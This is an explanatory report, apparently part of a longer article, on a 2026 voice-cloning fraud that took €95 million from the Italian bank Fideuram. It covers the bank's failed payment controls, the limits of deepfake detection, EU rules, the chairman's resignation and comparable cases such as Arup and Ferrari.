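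On the other hand, the call may have come just when Molesini was most likely to check, since people who doubt a text message naturally want to hear a person speak. In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong distrusted a message about a secret transaction until a video call with deepfaked colleagues reassured him. Il Post compares that case with Fideuram's. If Molesini had similar doubts, a voice he knew could have ended them, while a stranger's could have made him suspicious enough to phone Messina. Il Giornale calls the cloned voice a step up from earlier Italian frauds because even people who handle huge sums for a living now find it harder to tell a false caller from a real one.

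But the fraudsters did not have to choose a lawyer Molesini knew. Those who deceived the Indian company invented a role for a Swiss lawyer, and a listener can't notice that a stranger's voice is wrong. At Fideuram they could have used an unknown partner from the same firm, with the same letterhead and documents. He would have been less persuasive than an acquaintance, but probably good enough to convince a man who already believed that Messina had asked for his help. Cloning made the story more persuasive, but experienced managers had already fallen for it without cloning.

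Cloning probably makes a bigger difference to how many frauds people attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 50 succeeds and brings in €1 million. The average attempt then brings in €20,000. If hiring a convincing mimic and preparing the call costs €30,000, the fraud loses money on average. If software cuts the cost to €5,000, the average profit is €15,000, and the fraud would still be profitable if only one attempt in 150 succeeded. Fraudsters can then afford to try smaller companies and more cautious people, in languages they don't speak.

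The cost of imitating a voice hardly matters in a theft of €95 million, because a gang hoping for that much could easily pay an actor, as the false Le Drian's accomplices could pay for a mask. With or without voice-cloning software, the gang would still have to learn who controls the treasury, forge the papers, and find companies with bank accounts that can receive €5 million or €10 million at a time and pass it on before anyone blocks it.

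## Why did the bank's checks fail, and which checks would have worked?

Fideuram's checks failed mainly because the payments looked properly authorized. The real chairman asked for them, the real head of treasury had them made, and the paperwork seemed to support them. A call to the number Molesini already had for Messina would have stopped all eleven transfers. Matching the recipients' names to their accounts would probably have stopped none, and voice-detection software might not have helped either. Nobody has published a full account of Fideuram's payment controls, so part of the explanation has to be inferred from the dates and sizes of the payments.

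### How a bank releases a large payment

A bank's treasury normally divides the work on each payment among several people, a practice called separation of duties. Typically, one person agrees the deal, another enters the payment in the system and a third releases it. Most banks also use dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a payment separately. With these controls, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and a colleague has a chance to catch a typing mistake.

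Each approver can usually release payments only up to a set limit, and larger ones go to someone more senior or to a committee. People can get round a limit on single payments by splitting a large sum, so a careful bank also limits the daily total.

A treasury mostly pays the same recipients, such as other banks and the central bank, and keeps their account details on file. Before adding a new recipient, staff should find out who it is, why the bank owes it money and whether the account details came from it. They should also have a documented business reason for the payment, such as a signed contract or a board decision.

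### Which checks operated at Fideuram?

| Control | What the reports show |
|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Present in outline: the chairman made the request and the head of treasury had the payments made |
| Dual authorisation | Unreported |
| Limits | Unreported, but none stopped €47.6 million from leaving on 24 February |
| Checks on new recipients | Apparently missing, overridden or too weak, since the first payment left on the day of the first message |
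| Documented business reason | Present, but forged |
| Call to the real Messina or the real lawyer | Apparently never made |
| Checks after payment | Worked on 25 February, when at least seven payments had gone |

A bank of Fideuram's size very probably required a second person to approve each payment. But if that person worked for the head of treasury and heard the story from him, the second approval would have added little protection.

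Extra approvers sometimes add little protection. In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. The transfer was meant to pay them interest, but the three people who approved it all misunderstood the same setting in the software.

The four payments on the last day averaged €10.6 million, so at least one was above €10 million. If the head of treasury had a personal limit of €10 million, someone else must have approved that payment or made an exception.

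The total may not have looked strange, since Il Post describes a sum close to €100 million as normal for this kind of deal. The recipients should have looked much stranger, because a company that buys a bank normally pays the bank's owners, often through a neutral party that holds the money until the sale is complete. Fideuram was instead sending money to several Portuguese companies and to another company's account in Hong Kong. No report says whether anyone questioned these payments.

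If Fideuram had really paid €95 million towards a purchase by Intesa, the payment would also have amounted to a loan to its parent, which both companies would have had to record. Italian company law also requires a subsidiary to give its reasons when its parent influences a decision. If someone at Fideuram had asked Intesa's finance department for a loan agreement, the fraud would have failed.

### Why could a chairman set payments in motion?

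Under the Bank of Italy's governance rules, a bank's chairman has a non-executive role and should not manage the bank, even informally, so he should not be ordering payments. The European Banking Authority, which writes common guidance for the EU's bank supervisors, takes a similar position in its 2021 guidelines on internal governance. The chairman leads the board that oversees the managers, and he can't oversee them properly if he is also doing their job.

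The reports don't make clear whether Molesini ordered the payments or requested them. Reuters writes that he "instructed" his finance department, while il Giornale says the finance director acted *su indicazione del presidente*, which can mean anything from an instruction to a suggestion. The board may have given Molesini special powers, though nobody has reported that. More likely, the head of treasury had the power to make the payments and used it because of what Molesini said.

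Senior staff may also have been used to taking instructions from Molesini, who had been Fideuram's chief executive until 2020. The message from the fake chief executive had also prepared the head of treasury for the request.

A bank could tell its treasury to refuse any request a board member makes outside the normal procedure, so that fraudsters would gain much less by deceiving the chairman.

### Calling Messina back

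A call-back check confirms a request by contacting the supposed sender on a number already on file. Molesini had such a number, since Williams reports that the message came from a different one. A call before the first payment would have stopped all eleven. A call early on 24 February would have saved €90.2 million, and one early on 25 February would have saved the €42.565 million that went to Hong Kong.

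The check works however good the voice clone is, because the person checking chooses whom to ring. It would not have breached the supposed secrecy either, since the real Messina would have known about any genuine deal.

A call to verify the request has to go to the person who supposedly started it. Asking Molesini would not have been enough, because he believed the story himself. The phone number has to come from the bank's own records, because a number on the forged letterhead could have reached the fraudsters.

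The main obstacle is embarrassment, because few people want to ring the head of the group to ask whether he really wrote to them. A bank can remove the embarrassment by making the call compulsory above a certain amount, whoever makes the request, and by blocking the payment until someone has recorded the time of the call and the number used. Messina would have expected a call if Fideuram had had such a rule.

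A call-back can fail if a criminal has persuaded the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, because the criminal then receives the call. Nothing suggests that this happened to Messina, and also calling his office would have guarded against it.

A code phrase agreed in advance works on a similar principle. If Molesini and Messina had agreed on one and Molesini had insisted on hearing it from the false Messina, he would have stopped all eleven payments, because imitating Messina's tone would not have helped the fraudster answer. But Molesini would have had to be suspicious enough to ask. People also forget phrases they rarely use, so a fraudster who claims to have forgotten one may still be believed. A phrase would have been less useful against the false lawyer, because few people agree on one with a professional acquaintance.

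### A second approver outside the secret

Another approver would have stopped the payments only if that person could check the story independently. An approver in Fideuram's treasury would have seen the same forged documents and heard the same explanation, but one in Intesa's finance or legal department could have checked and found that nobody there was working on the takeover.

The demand for secrecy was no reason to leave such a person out. A listed company in the EU must keep a list of the people who know about a plan of this kind, and it can add names at any time. An approver could have asked Intesa to be added to the list for this takeover, and Intesa would have had to answer that no such list existed.

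This check could also have stopped all eleven payments, but it depends more on the approver than a call-back does. The approver must be willing to delay a deal that the chairman calls urgent, and an approver who reports to the chairman or the head of treasury has a good reason to let it through.

### A delay for new recipients

A waiting period alone might not have saved any money. If Fideuram had held every payment to a new foreign recipient for 24 hours, the first payment would have left on 24 February, the next six on 25 February and the last four on 26 February. Banco BPI's warning came after money had reached Portugal, so it would probably have come a day later too.

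A delay helps if someone uses it to check the request, but apparently nobody did during the two nights between the payments. Still, a longer wait would have forced the fraudsters to keep the story going, and they might have made a mistake or Molesini might have run into the real Messina.

A better version would have sent one payment to a new recipient, then waited several days before sending more to anyone connected with the same deal. Only the first €4.98 million would have been at risk while Fideuram waited for signs of trouble. But BPI might not have raised the alarm over a single payment, and the fraudsters could have used the wait to reassure Molesini.

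### Verification of Payee

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer Verification of Payee, a check that tells a payer whether the recipient's name matches the account number. The payer's bank sends the name and number to the recipient's bank, which replies within seconds that they match, nearly match or don't match. The payer can still send the money after a warning.

The check works well against a fraudster who sends a genuine supplier's name with his own account number. The Fideuram fraudsters didn't need to disguise an account this way. According to Il Post, their emails gave both company and account details. If the company names were the account holders' real names, as seems likely, the check would have reported a match. A match might even have made the payments look safer, although it doesn't establish that the company is honest or that the bank has a reason to pay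 it.

It did not cover four of the eleven payments anyway, because they went to Hong Kong. It may not have covered the other seven either, because the EU rules exempt payments that go through large-value payment systems, which banks often use for sums of this size. It is unclear which system carried the Portuguese payments.

Checking the companies receiving the money would have been more useful. Public company registers can show when a company was founded, who runs it and its stated business. A firm with no visible connection to banking would have been an unlikely recipient of a payment to buy a bank.

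### Could software have caught the voice?

Detection software looks for traces that artificial speech leaves in a recording. Developers train it on thousands of real and fake clips to score new ones, and it raises an alarm when a score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real speech.

Such software does much worse on real-world fakes than on the clips used to develop it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or sent to a detection website in 2024. It tested three freely available detectors by measuring how often each gave a fake a higher score than a real recording, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detectors had been right at least 99% of the time on older test sets, but were right only 43% to 58% of the time on the new recordings.

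Commercial detectors did better. The best of the eight audio detectors Chandra and colleagues tested was right 89% of the time and caught 84% of the fakes. Their figures imply it also flagged roughly 7% of the genuine recordings. These results may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings they couldn't trace to a source.

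Detectors might also do worse on a call in Italian. The best of the free detectors reached 86% accuracy after being retrained on part of the new material, but accuracy averaged about 7% lower on languages other than English. Background noise caused a similar drop.

Results from 2026 vary even more. Researchers often report an equal error rate, which *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) defines as the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of real clips it flags equals the share of fakes it misses. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), eleven academic detectors had rates between 40% and 50% on social-media deepfakes in 14 languages. Several detectors had rates of 38% to 56% on speech that had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

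The best commercial audio deepfake detectors are now close to perfect on clean recordings, but others are far less accurate. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports the October 2026 results of a test by the company Podonos. The two leading detectors, both made by the authors' own company, were right on 99.93% of 4,524 clips. The weakest of the 18 commercial entries was right on 71% of the clips it accepted and flagged more than half of the real ones as fake.

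Those clips were in English and averaged less than five seconds, and the real ones came from public collections of speech recordings. Podonos has also made versions that sound like phone calls, but Selvarajan and colleagues write that it has not yet published results for them. Fake voices may be much harder to detect in phone calls. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) suggests that some detectors rely on faint high-frequency traces, which noise and compression easily destroy. A traditional phone line would also remove these traces.

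Speech from new cloning systems is also harder to detect. Müller and Choong ran a detector on the clips from their listening game, and it was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on the chatbot-like systems and 85% on diffusion systems, which turn random noise into speech step by step.

Even an accurate detector would have needed access to the call. Banks can install detectors in their call centres, but the false lawyer apparently rang Molesini directly. If the call came through WhatsApp, its encryption would have prevented the bank's systems from analysing the audio, so the detector would have had to run on his phone. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), most detectors also need a complete recording, while the audio of a live call reaches them in pieces.

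If a detector had raised an alarm during the call, Molesini might have stopped all eleven payments. But the best detector in Chandra and colleagues' test missed about one fake in six. A miss could have done harm, because an all-clear would have given Molesini one more reason to trust the caller. If the fraudsters used a human mimic, even a perfect detector would have raised no alarm at a real human voice.

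### What false alarms cost

Suppose a bank screens 100,000 calls a month and ten of them use a cloned voice. These numbers are invented, but they show how much work a small error rate can create. A detector that catches 84% of fakes and flags 7% of real callers would catch about eight clones and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 800 would be for a cloned voice. If each false alarm took an employee five minutes to clear up, the bank would spend more than 580 hours a month on them, and employees would soon assume that every alarm was false.

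The leading detectors in the Podonos test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real clips as fake. At that rate, the same bank would spend a little over eight hours a month on about 100 false alarms. About one alarm in 11 would be right, which is often enough for employees to take alarms seriously. These estimates assume the detectors would do as well on phone calls as on clean clips.

False alarms are much less of a burden if the bank uses the software only for calls about very large payments, because each one then requires only a call-back to someone such as Messina. But a call-back takes so little effort when €5 million is at stake that the bank might as well make one for every such call, whether or not the software flags it.

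### What the rules required

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's main law on how financial firms protect their computer systems, has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to manage technology risks, test their defences, monitor their technology suppliers and report major incidents to supervisors.

DORA fits this fraud poorly because nobody is reported to have broken into Fideuram's systems. It does require banks to give security training to all staff, including senior managers, and expects board members to keep their knowledge up to date. It is not known what training Molesini or the head of treasury had received.

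The duty to report incidents might also apply. DORA's definition of a payment-related incident includes events that don't involve technology if they harm the authenticity of payment data or affect payment services in certain other ways. A lawyer could argue either that forged payment instructions qualify or that the payment data were authentic because Fideuram's own staff entered them. It is not public whether Fideuram reported the fraud under DORA.

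The European Banking Authority's governance guidelines address the failure more directly. Under these guidelines, banks should give conflicting tasks in a transaction to different people and keep the chairman's role separate from day-to-day management. If Molesini's word was enough to get €95 million out of the treasury, Fideuram may have met the first requirement on paper without achieving its purpose.

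### Whom do the new payment rules protect?

In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which did not yet apply when the fraud took place. Under current EU law, customers can usually get a refund for a payment they didn't authorise, but often not for one they were tricked into making. One of the main changes in the new rules would normally require banks to refund consumers who send money because a fraudster posed as their bank, provided they report the fraud to the police and tell the bank.

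Fideuram would not qualify for a refund under the new rules, because it is not a consumer and the fraudsters posed as its parent company's chief executive and a lawyer, not as its bank. A small business that paid a false supplier wouldn't qualify either. But if someone posing as a Fideuram employee persuaded a client to transfer money, Fideuram would usually have to refund the client.

One reason to leave banks out is that a bank writes its own payment procedures and can train its own staff, while a consumer has little power to change how payments work. If another bank had to cover Fideuram's loss, Fideuram would have less reason to improve its checks.

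### How have the supervisors responded?

Neither the Bank of Italy nor the European Central Bank, which directly supervises Intesa Sanpaolo and its group, appears to have commented publicly on the Fideuram case. EU law restricts what supervisors can disclose about individual banks, so they may have asked Fideuram for explanations or ordered changes without announcing it.

The ECB wrote to banks about AI between the fraud and its disclosure. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, told chief executives to prepare for AI that can find and exploit software flaws faster than before, in a letter of 7 July 2026 titled *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). She sent it to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly and asked for action plans by 31 October, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

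In the letter, Buch cites DORA and asks banks to repair software faster, watch their networks more closely and check their suppliers. She doesn't mention cloned voices or people posing as executives. Her closest recommendation is training that suits the risks people face. She also recommends "continuous verification" of users and devices, but to protect computer systems. A bank could do everything in the letter and still send money to fraudsters if its chairman believed a WhatsApp message.

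The Bank of Italy has mostly addressed the public. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bankitalia-Abi* reports that the central bank, the Italian banking association, the police and others relaunched "I Navigati", a campaign of videos and podcasts, on 9 October, two weeks after the Fideuram story broke. They cited the spread of frauds that use AI. Banca d'Italia's *I Navigati* (2026) says the campaign is for citizens, families and businesses.

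The fraud reports in the central bank's published figures also come largely from the public. The central bank received about 750 reports of suspected fraud in 2025, 2% more than the year before, according to Teleborsa's *Bankitalia*. The number involving misuse of its name and logo doubled to about 60.

In November 2026 fraudsters tried the first step of the Fideuram deception by posing as Fabio Panetta, the governor of Italy's central bank. Banca d'Italia's *Tentativi di truffa tramite falsi profili WhatsApp* (2026), a notice of 19 November, warns of messages from a false WhatsApp profile with his name and picture, and says the aim was probably financial fraud.

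## Did the chairman lose his post over the fraud?

Paolo Molesini resigned, and no source shows that anyone removed him. The fraud probably contributed to his departure, because he left only 15 days after the last payment. But the official statement gave personal reasons, and nobody involved has publicly contradicted it.

### The resignation

TechSpot first says that the scam cost Molesini his position, but later in the same article it says that he resigned without giving a specific explanation and that the fraud "might explain" why. Only the later, weaker claim fits what Reuters reported.

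According to il Giornale, the bank is not known to have taken any action against Molesini. Intesa has disclosed a dismissal in another case. Its *Half-yearly report as at 30 June 2026* (2026) describes how the group suspended and then dismissed an employee who had looked at customers' data without a work reason, and reported him to prosecutors. However, that employee was suspected of deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody has accused Molesini of any.

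If Intesa wanted Molesini to go, it had good reason to let him resign, though no report says that it asked him to. Under Italian law, shareholders can remove a director at any time, but they owe him damages if they had no just cause. Intesa owns Fideuram, so it could have voted Molesini out, but the two sides might then have argued publicly in court about whether being deceived was just cause.

### Was the timing a coincidence?

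Molesini had been chairman since February 2020, according to FIRSTonline, and Intesa Sanpaolo confirmed him in the post in 2024. If chairmen stay for six years on average, the chance that one leaves in any given 15 days is about one in 146. My guess is that one in ten chairmen deceived on this scale would leave within 15 days because of it. If so, a departure in that period would be about 15 times as likely to result from the fraud as to be a coincidence.

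That is probably too high, because boards often change in spring, when shareholders approve the annual accounts. Even if an ordinary departure was four times as likely in those two weeks, the fraud would still be the better explanation by more than three to one.

Fideuram's board met on 12 March and approved the merger of its Irish fund company into Eurizon, the group's main asset manager. Whatever his reason for leaving, Molesini may have waited for that meeting to step down, which would explain the exact date.

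The official statement could be true even if the chairman's departure was linked to the fraud. He may have felt ashamed or exhausted after helping criminals take €95 million from his own bank, and those are personal reasons. He may also have thought the bank could review its controls more freely without him.

His other positions might offer a clue to why he resigned. FIRSTonline lists him as chairman of Intesa Sanpaolo Private Banking, which Fideuram owns, of Assoreti, and of the Querini Stampalia Foundation in Venice. Someone who resigns because of illness or family trouble would probably give up most of his posts, while someone who resigns because of a fraud at one bank might keep those outside the group. The reports on the fraud don't mention whether he kept any.

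### The succession and the other staff

The press reports on the fraud call Molesini the former chairman but don't name his successor. On 15 April, about a month after he left, Intesa Sanpaolo (2026) announced changes to the division that includes Fideuram, under a headline about strengthening its governance. The changes created one unit for digital transformation and another for expansion abroad, and have no visible connection to the fraud. The announcement mentions neither payment controls nor a new Fideuram chairman.

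Lino Mainolfi, Fideuram's chief executive since 2024, kept his job. He comments on the bank's half-year results as chief executive in *Fideuram*, a 17 August news item from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The fraudsters probably wrote to the head of treasury in the name of Fideuram's own chief executive, which would mean they impersonated Mainolfi.

No report mentions any consequences for the head of treasury. He may have kept his job, moved elsewhere in the group or left quietly. Italian law requires an employer to raise a disciplinary charge promptly, so if Fideuram had not raised one by September, it probably never will.

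Fideuram could sue Molesini for careless management until March 2031, because a company has up to five years after a director leaves office to bring such a claim. It would have to show that he fell short of the care that his role and experience required, and that this caused the loss.

### Why did the public hear nothing for seven months?

Fideuram had no general duty to announce the fraud. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company with listed securities to publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to move the price of the company's securities significantly if published. Fideuram's shares are not listed, so a duty to disclose would depend on whether the fraud was important enough to affect the price of Intesa's shares.

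The chairman almost certainly didn't lose his post over the money alone. Intesa made €8,617 million before tax in the first half of 2026, so the missing €39.5 million is less than 0.5% of that, or about 20 hours' profit. On the day of the alarm, when Fideuram didn't know whether any of the €95 million would come back, the possible loss was still only about two days' profit.

The regulation sets no percentage, however, and the test is what a reasonable investor would take into account. An investor might care less about €39.5 million than about learning that a WhatsApp message could get €95 million out of a group bank in three days. That is the best argument that Intesa should have announced the fraud, but it is hard to show that this news would have moved the share price of so large a group.

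A company may delay publishing inside information to protect its legitimate interests, provided the delay doesn't mislead the public and the information stays secret. If the information leaks, the company must publish it. Intesa declined to comment when the story broke, which suggests it had never classed the fraud as inside information.

The investigation gave both banks another reason to stay silent, at least at first. The account holders in Portugal would soon have noticed that their money was blocked, but people further along the route may not have known how much the investigators had traced. This reason weakened after May, when the authorities carried out the decree. The silence also left other banks without a warning they could have used. Fideuram could have warned them privately, because DORA allows banks to share information about threats in confidence.

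Banks must tell their supervisors more than they must tell the public. If Fideuram classed the fraud as a major incident under DORA, which is doubtful, it had to send a first report within four hours of classifying it and no later than 24 hours after learning of the incident. Regardless of DORA, large banks must record every operational loss of €20,000 or more for their supervisors. An operational loss is one caused by failed procedures, people or systems, or by outside events, and Intesa's definition includes fraud.

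### Traces in the accounts

An investor reading Intesa's half-yearly report could have seen an unusual expense but not its cause. Under income and expenses not strictly related to operations, the report lists a net expense of €80 million, compared with income of €21 million a year earlier. Intesa explains the €80 million only as "other expenses of different nature". The size of the fraud does not explain why Intesa wrote so little, because the same report includes several paragraphs on a data-protection fine of €31.8 million. However, the regulator had already announced that fine, and Intesa was still contesting it in court.

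Intesa's figures don't clearly match the €38 million charge that, according to Zazoom, La Verità found in Fideuram's own accounts. Intesa's private-banking division, which Fideuram coordinates, shows a net expense of only €9 million on the same line. Either the division had about €29 million of gains to set against the charge, or the group recorded part of it elsewhere. Intesa also says that the €80 million arose mainly in the second quarter, while the fraud took place in the first. A bank may wait to record a loss until it has a better idea of what it will recover, and the May decree could have settled that. Intesa's figures therefore neither confirm nor rule out that the charge came from the fraud.

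Intesa publishes its operational losses once a year, in a separate report on risk and capital as at 31 December. The 2026 figures should therefore include the fraud, but readers may not be able to identify it because the report's tables give totals and don't describe single cases.

### FACC and Pathé

Other companies have treated the people involved in such frauds much more harshly. FACC, a listed Austrian maker of aircraft parts, announced in January 2016 that fraudsters had taken about €50 million. Someone posing as the chief executive, Walter Stephan, had emailed a finance employee and asked for money for a secret acquisition. FACC could hardly have kept the fraud quiet, since it cost the company €41.9 million after some of the money was blocked and turned an operating profit of about €18 million for the year into a loss of about €23 million.

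FACC dismissed its finance chief within weeks. In May 2016 its supervisory board removed Stephan with immediate effect, saying he had severely violated his duties, particularly in connection with the fraud. The company later sued the two former executives for €10 million, arguing they had failed to set up adequate controls. According to the Austrian press, a regional court rejected the claim in 2019.

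Stephan's case is an imperfect parallel to Molesini's because the fraudsters did not deceive Stephan. They used his name in an email to deceive someone else, as the Fideuram fraudsters used Messina's name. FACC blamed Stephan for running a company in which such an email could succeed. By that standard, the first people to question at Fideuram would be those responsible for its payment controls, not a non-executive chairman.

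Pathé, the cinema chain whose Dutch branch lost more than €19 million in 2018, is a closer match, because the fraudsters deceived the two executives who lost their jobs. The French parent company first suspended and then dismissed the Dutch managing director, Dertje Meijer, and the finance director, Edwin Slutter. Slutter went to court, and that autumn an Amsterdam judge overturned his instant dismissal but ended his contract from 1 December 2018 and awarded him his salary until then. Nobody suspected him of helping the fraudsters, but he had missed warning signs, a mistake the court treated as too small for instant dismissal.

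Employers have also sued junior staff. Peebles Media, a Scottish publisher, dismissed Patricia Reilly, an employee who had sent almost £200,000 to someone posing as her boss, and then sued her for the roughly £108,000 that its bank had not refunded. She said she had never had training on this kind of fraud. The Court of Session in Edinburgh rejected the claim in 2019. The FACC and Peebles rulings suggest that a company will struggle to recover money lost to fraudsters from its own people, even when it can dismiss them.

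### Should a deceived executive lose his job?

The case for holding Molesini responsible rests on his position and on what he could have noticed. A bank pays its chairman partly for his judgement, and the treasury gave his word great weight. The message came from a number he didn't have for Messina, and he had two nights to ring the number he did have. Staff will also resent the unfairness if a chairman keeps his job after a €95 million fraud when a junior employee can lose hers over £200,000. Executives who expect no consequences may also be less willing to put up with tedious checks.

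On the other hand, Molesini was the target of a carefully prepared crime. The deception looks more obvious now because readers know how it ended. Removing him would not have fixed the controls, and it might have let the bank treat a weak procedure as one man's mistake. Someone who has been through such a fraud is also unlikely to fall for another.

Punishment also affects how fast people report mistakes. An employee who expects to be dismissed has a reason to delay reporting and hope that the deal is real. In a payment fraud, the speed of reporting can matter more than anything else. About three quarters of the money sent to Portugal disappeared within a day or two of arriving. If the alarm had come a day later and the Hong Kong money had disappeared at the same rate, Fideuram would have lost about €32 million more.

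Research in hospitals provides some evidence for this effect. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared eight nursing units and found more recorded drug errors in those with better-regarded managers. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to admit errors, not that they made more. Eight units is a very small sample, but the effect may be stronger in a bank, because a banker reporting a missing €50 million risks more than a nurse reporting a wrong dose.

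A 2014 EU regulation bars airlines from punishing staff for a safety problem they report, unless they acted deliberately or showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk. A bank could similarly promise that nobody will lose their job over a payment they report within an hour of becoming suspicious, while still punishing anyone who skips a compulsory call-back. This would give staff a reason to follow the procedure and to speak up when it fails.

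Such a promise might not have helped Molesini, because as far as is known, neither he nor the head of treasury raised the alarm. The fairest way to judge him would be by whether Fideuram had a rule in February 2026 requiring him to confirm the request with Messina on a known number. If he ignored such a rule, the bank had good grounds to want him gone. If no such rule existed, the board he chaired shares the blame with the managers who should have proposed it.

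## How does the case compare with earlier frauds that used cloned voices or faces?

Fideuram sent about three times as much money as the victim of any comparable fraud on public record. In the next largest case, in 2020, a Japanese company's Hong Kong branch sent $35 million after a call in what investigators say was its director's cloned voice. The amounts actually lost in the two cases may be almost equal. Earlier fraudsters also used WhatsApp messages, stories of secret takeovers and fake lawyers. The Fideuram case stands out mainly because the victim was a bank and the fraudsters cloned an outsider's voice to confirm what the boss had supposedly written.

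### The boss on the phone

The earliest well-documented case dates from March 2019. The chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and the executive paid. He had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019).

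The fraudsters rang twice more, first to say that the parent company had sent a refund and later that day to ask for another payment. By then the executive had noticed that the refund hadn't arrived and that the latest call came from an Austrian number, so he refused. The €220,000 had already left Hungary for Mexico and other places. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, paid its claim in full.

The evidence that the fraudsters used AI was thin. It came from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer, who believed they had used commercial software. He copied his own voice with one such product and thought the result sounded real. His test suggests that a convincing clone was possible in 2019, but it can't show that the caller used one, and the public evidence on Fideuram has the same weakness.

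The 2020 case resembles Fideuram's much more closely. The main source is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021), a court filing in which the department sought power to collect bank records for investigators in Dubai. According to the filing, a branch manager took a call on 15 January 2020 from someone who sounded like the company's director. The caller said the company was about to buy another company and that a lawyer would coordinate the purchase. The manager then received emails from the supposed lawyer, with a letter of authorisation from the director, and sent $35 million to several accounts.

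The investigators counted at least 17 people in the scheme and concluded that the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology, though the filing doesn't explain how they reached that conclusion. By 22 January about $416,000, just over 1% of the money, had reached two accounts in the United States. It isn't public how the company discovered the fraud or whether it recovered any of the money.

Many retellings describe the victim as a bank. The 311 Institute, for example, says a bank manager in Hong Kong took the call. The filing mentions only a "Victim Company", and the words "branch manager" may have misled people. Forbes, which found the filing, updated its article in May 2023 after the Emirati foreign ministry explained that the victim was a Japanese business, and the website cur.at carries the corrected text.

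### Faces on a video call

In January 2024 fraudsters took HK$200 million ($25.6 million) from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee doubted a message about a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of Arup's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that he put his suspicions aside and made 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. The company began its own inquiries about a week after the first contact. The police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

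The Arup fraud is the best confirmed of the large cases, because a company spokesperson told Fortune that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Neither Fideuram nor the Japanese company has said anything similar in public.

The call may have been simpler than it sounds. Hong Kong police said at the time that the fraudsters had probably prepared the video in advance from public footage. The figures on the screen asked the employee to introduce himself, gave him orders and ended the meeting without real conversation. An employee is unlikely to ask his superiors the questions that would expose a prepared fake.

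A smaller case in Singapore followed the same pattern in March 2025. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), someone posing as a multinational company's chief financial officer wrote to its finance director on WhatsApp and told them to join a video conference about a restructuring. The company lost more than $499,000, which the police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and held four days after the first message.

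AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications, adds that HSBC became suspicious when a request for another $1.4 million arrived the day after the payment. It also says the fraudsters cloned several executives' faces and voices in real time. The police refer more cautiously to "digital manipulation".

### Two attempts that failed

In May 2024 the Guardian reported an attempted fraud against WPP, the British advertising group. The fraudsters set up a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of Mark Read, then WPP's chief executive, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. In the meeting they played YouTube footage of another senior executive and spoke in a clone of that person's voice. They posed as Read only in the meeting's chat window, with the camera off. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, in order to get money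 and personal details, but failed.

The attempt on Ferrari in July 2024 began almost exactly as the Fideuram fraud did. Bloomberg reported that an executive received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number, sent by someone posing as Benedetto Vigna, Ferrari's chief executive. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, asked for discretion and told him to expect a confidentiality agreement from a lawyer. Someone then phoned him in a good imitation of Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent, and said he was using a different number because the matter was so confidential.

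The executive thought the voice sounded slightly mechanical. He apologised and said he needed to check who was calling. When he asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, *Decalogue of Complexity* by Alberto Felice De Toni, the caller hung up.

The question was good because its answer was recent and private. A fraudster can look up where two executives went to university or when they first worked together, but is unlikely to know what they discussed last week. Unlike a code phrase, the question also required no preparation. Molesini could have asked the false lawyer a similar question about their last meeting, but he would first have needed a reason for doubt. The Ferrari executive was suspicious because of the phone number and the sound of the voice.

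Few companies publicise failed frauds, so these two attempts are probably only two of many. They suggest that a good clone often isn't enough for a fraud to succeed, but we can't estimate the failure rate from them.

### The false defence minister

In early February 2025 fraudsters used software to imitate the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and asked rich Italians for money to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. The gang that impersonated the French minister Le Drian a decade earlier had told much the same story, but used a silicone mask.

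The calls appeared to come from government offices in Rome, according to Global Village Space's *Italian business tycoons targeted in AI voice scam* (2025). The targets included the designer Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, and members of the Beretta and Menarini families. Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former owner of Inter Milan football club, is the only target known to have paid. He sent nearly €1 million.

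Coinlive's *Sophisticated Scam Targets Prominent Italians Using AI Voice Technology* quotes Crosetto's account of how one victim learned of the fraud. A businessman got the minister's real number and called him. He said that Crosetto had phoned him earlier, that a "General" had then given him an account number, and that he had already made a very large transfer. Crosetto told him it was a scam and alerted the Carabinieri. The businessman was most likely Moratti, since nobody else is known to have paid.

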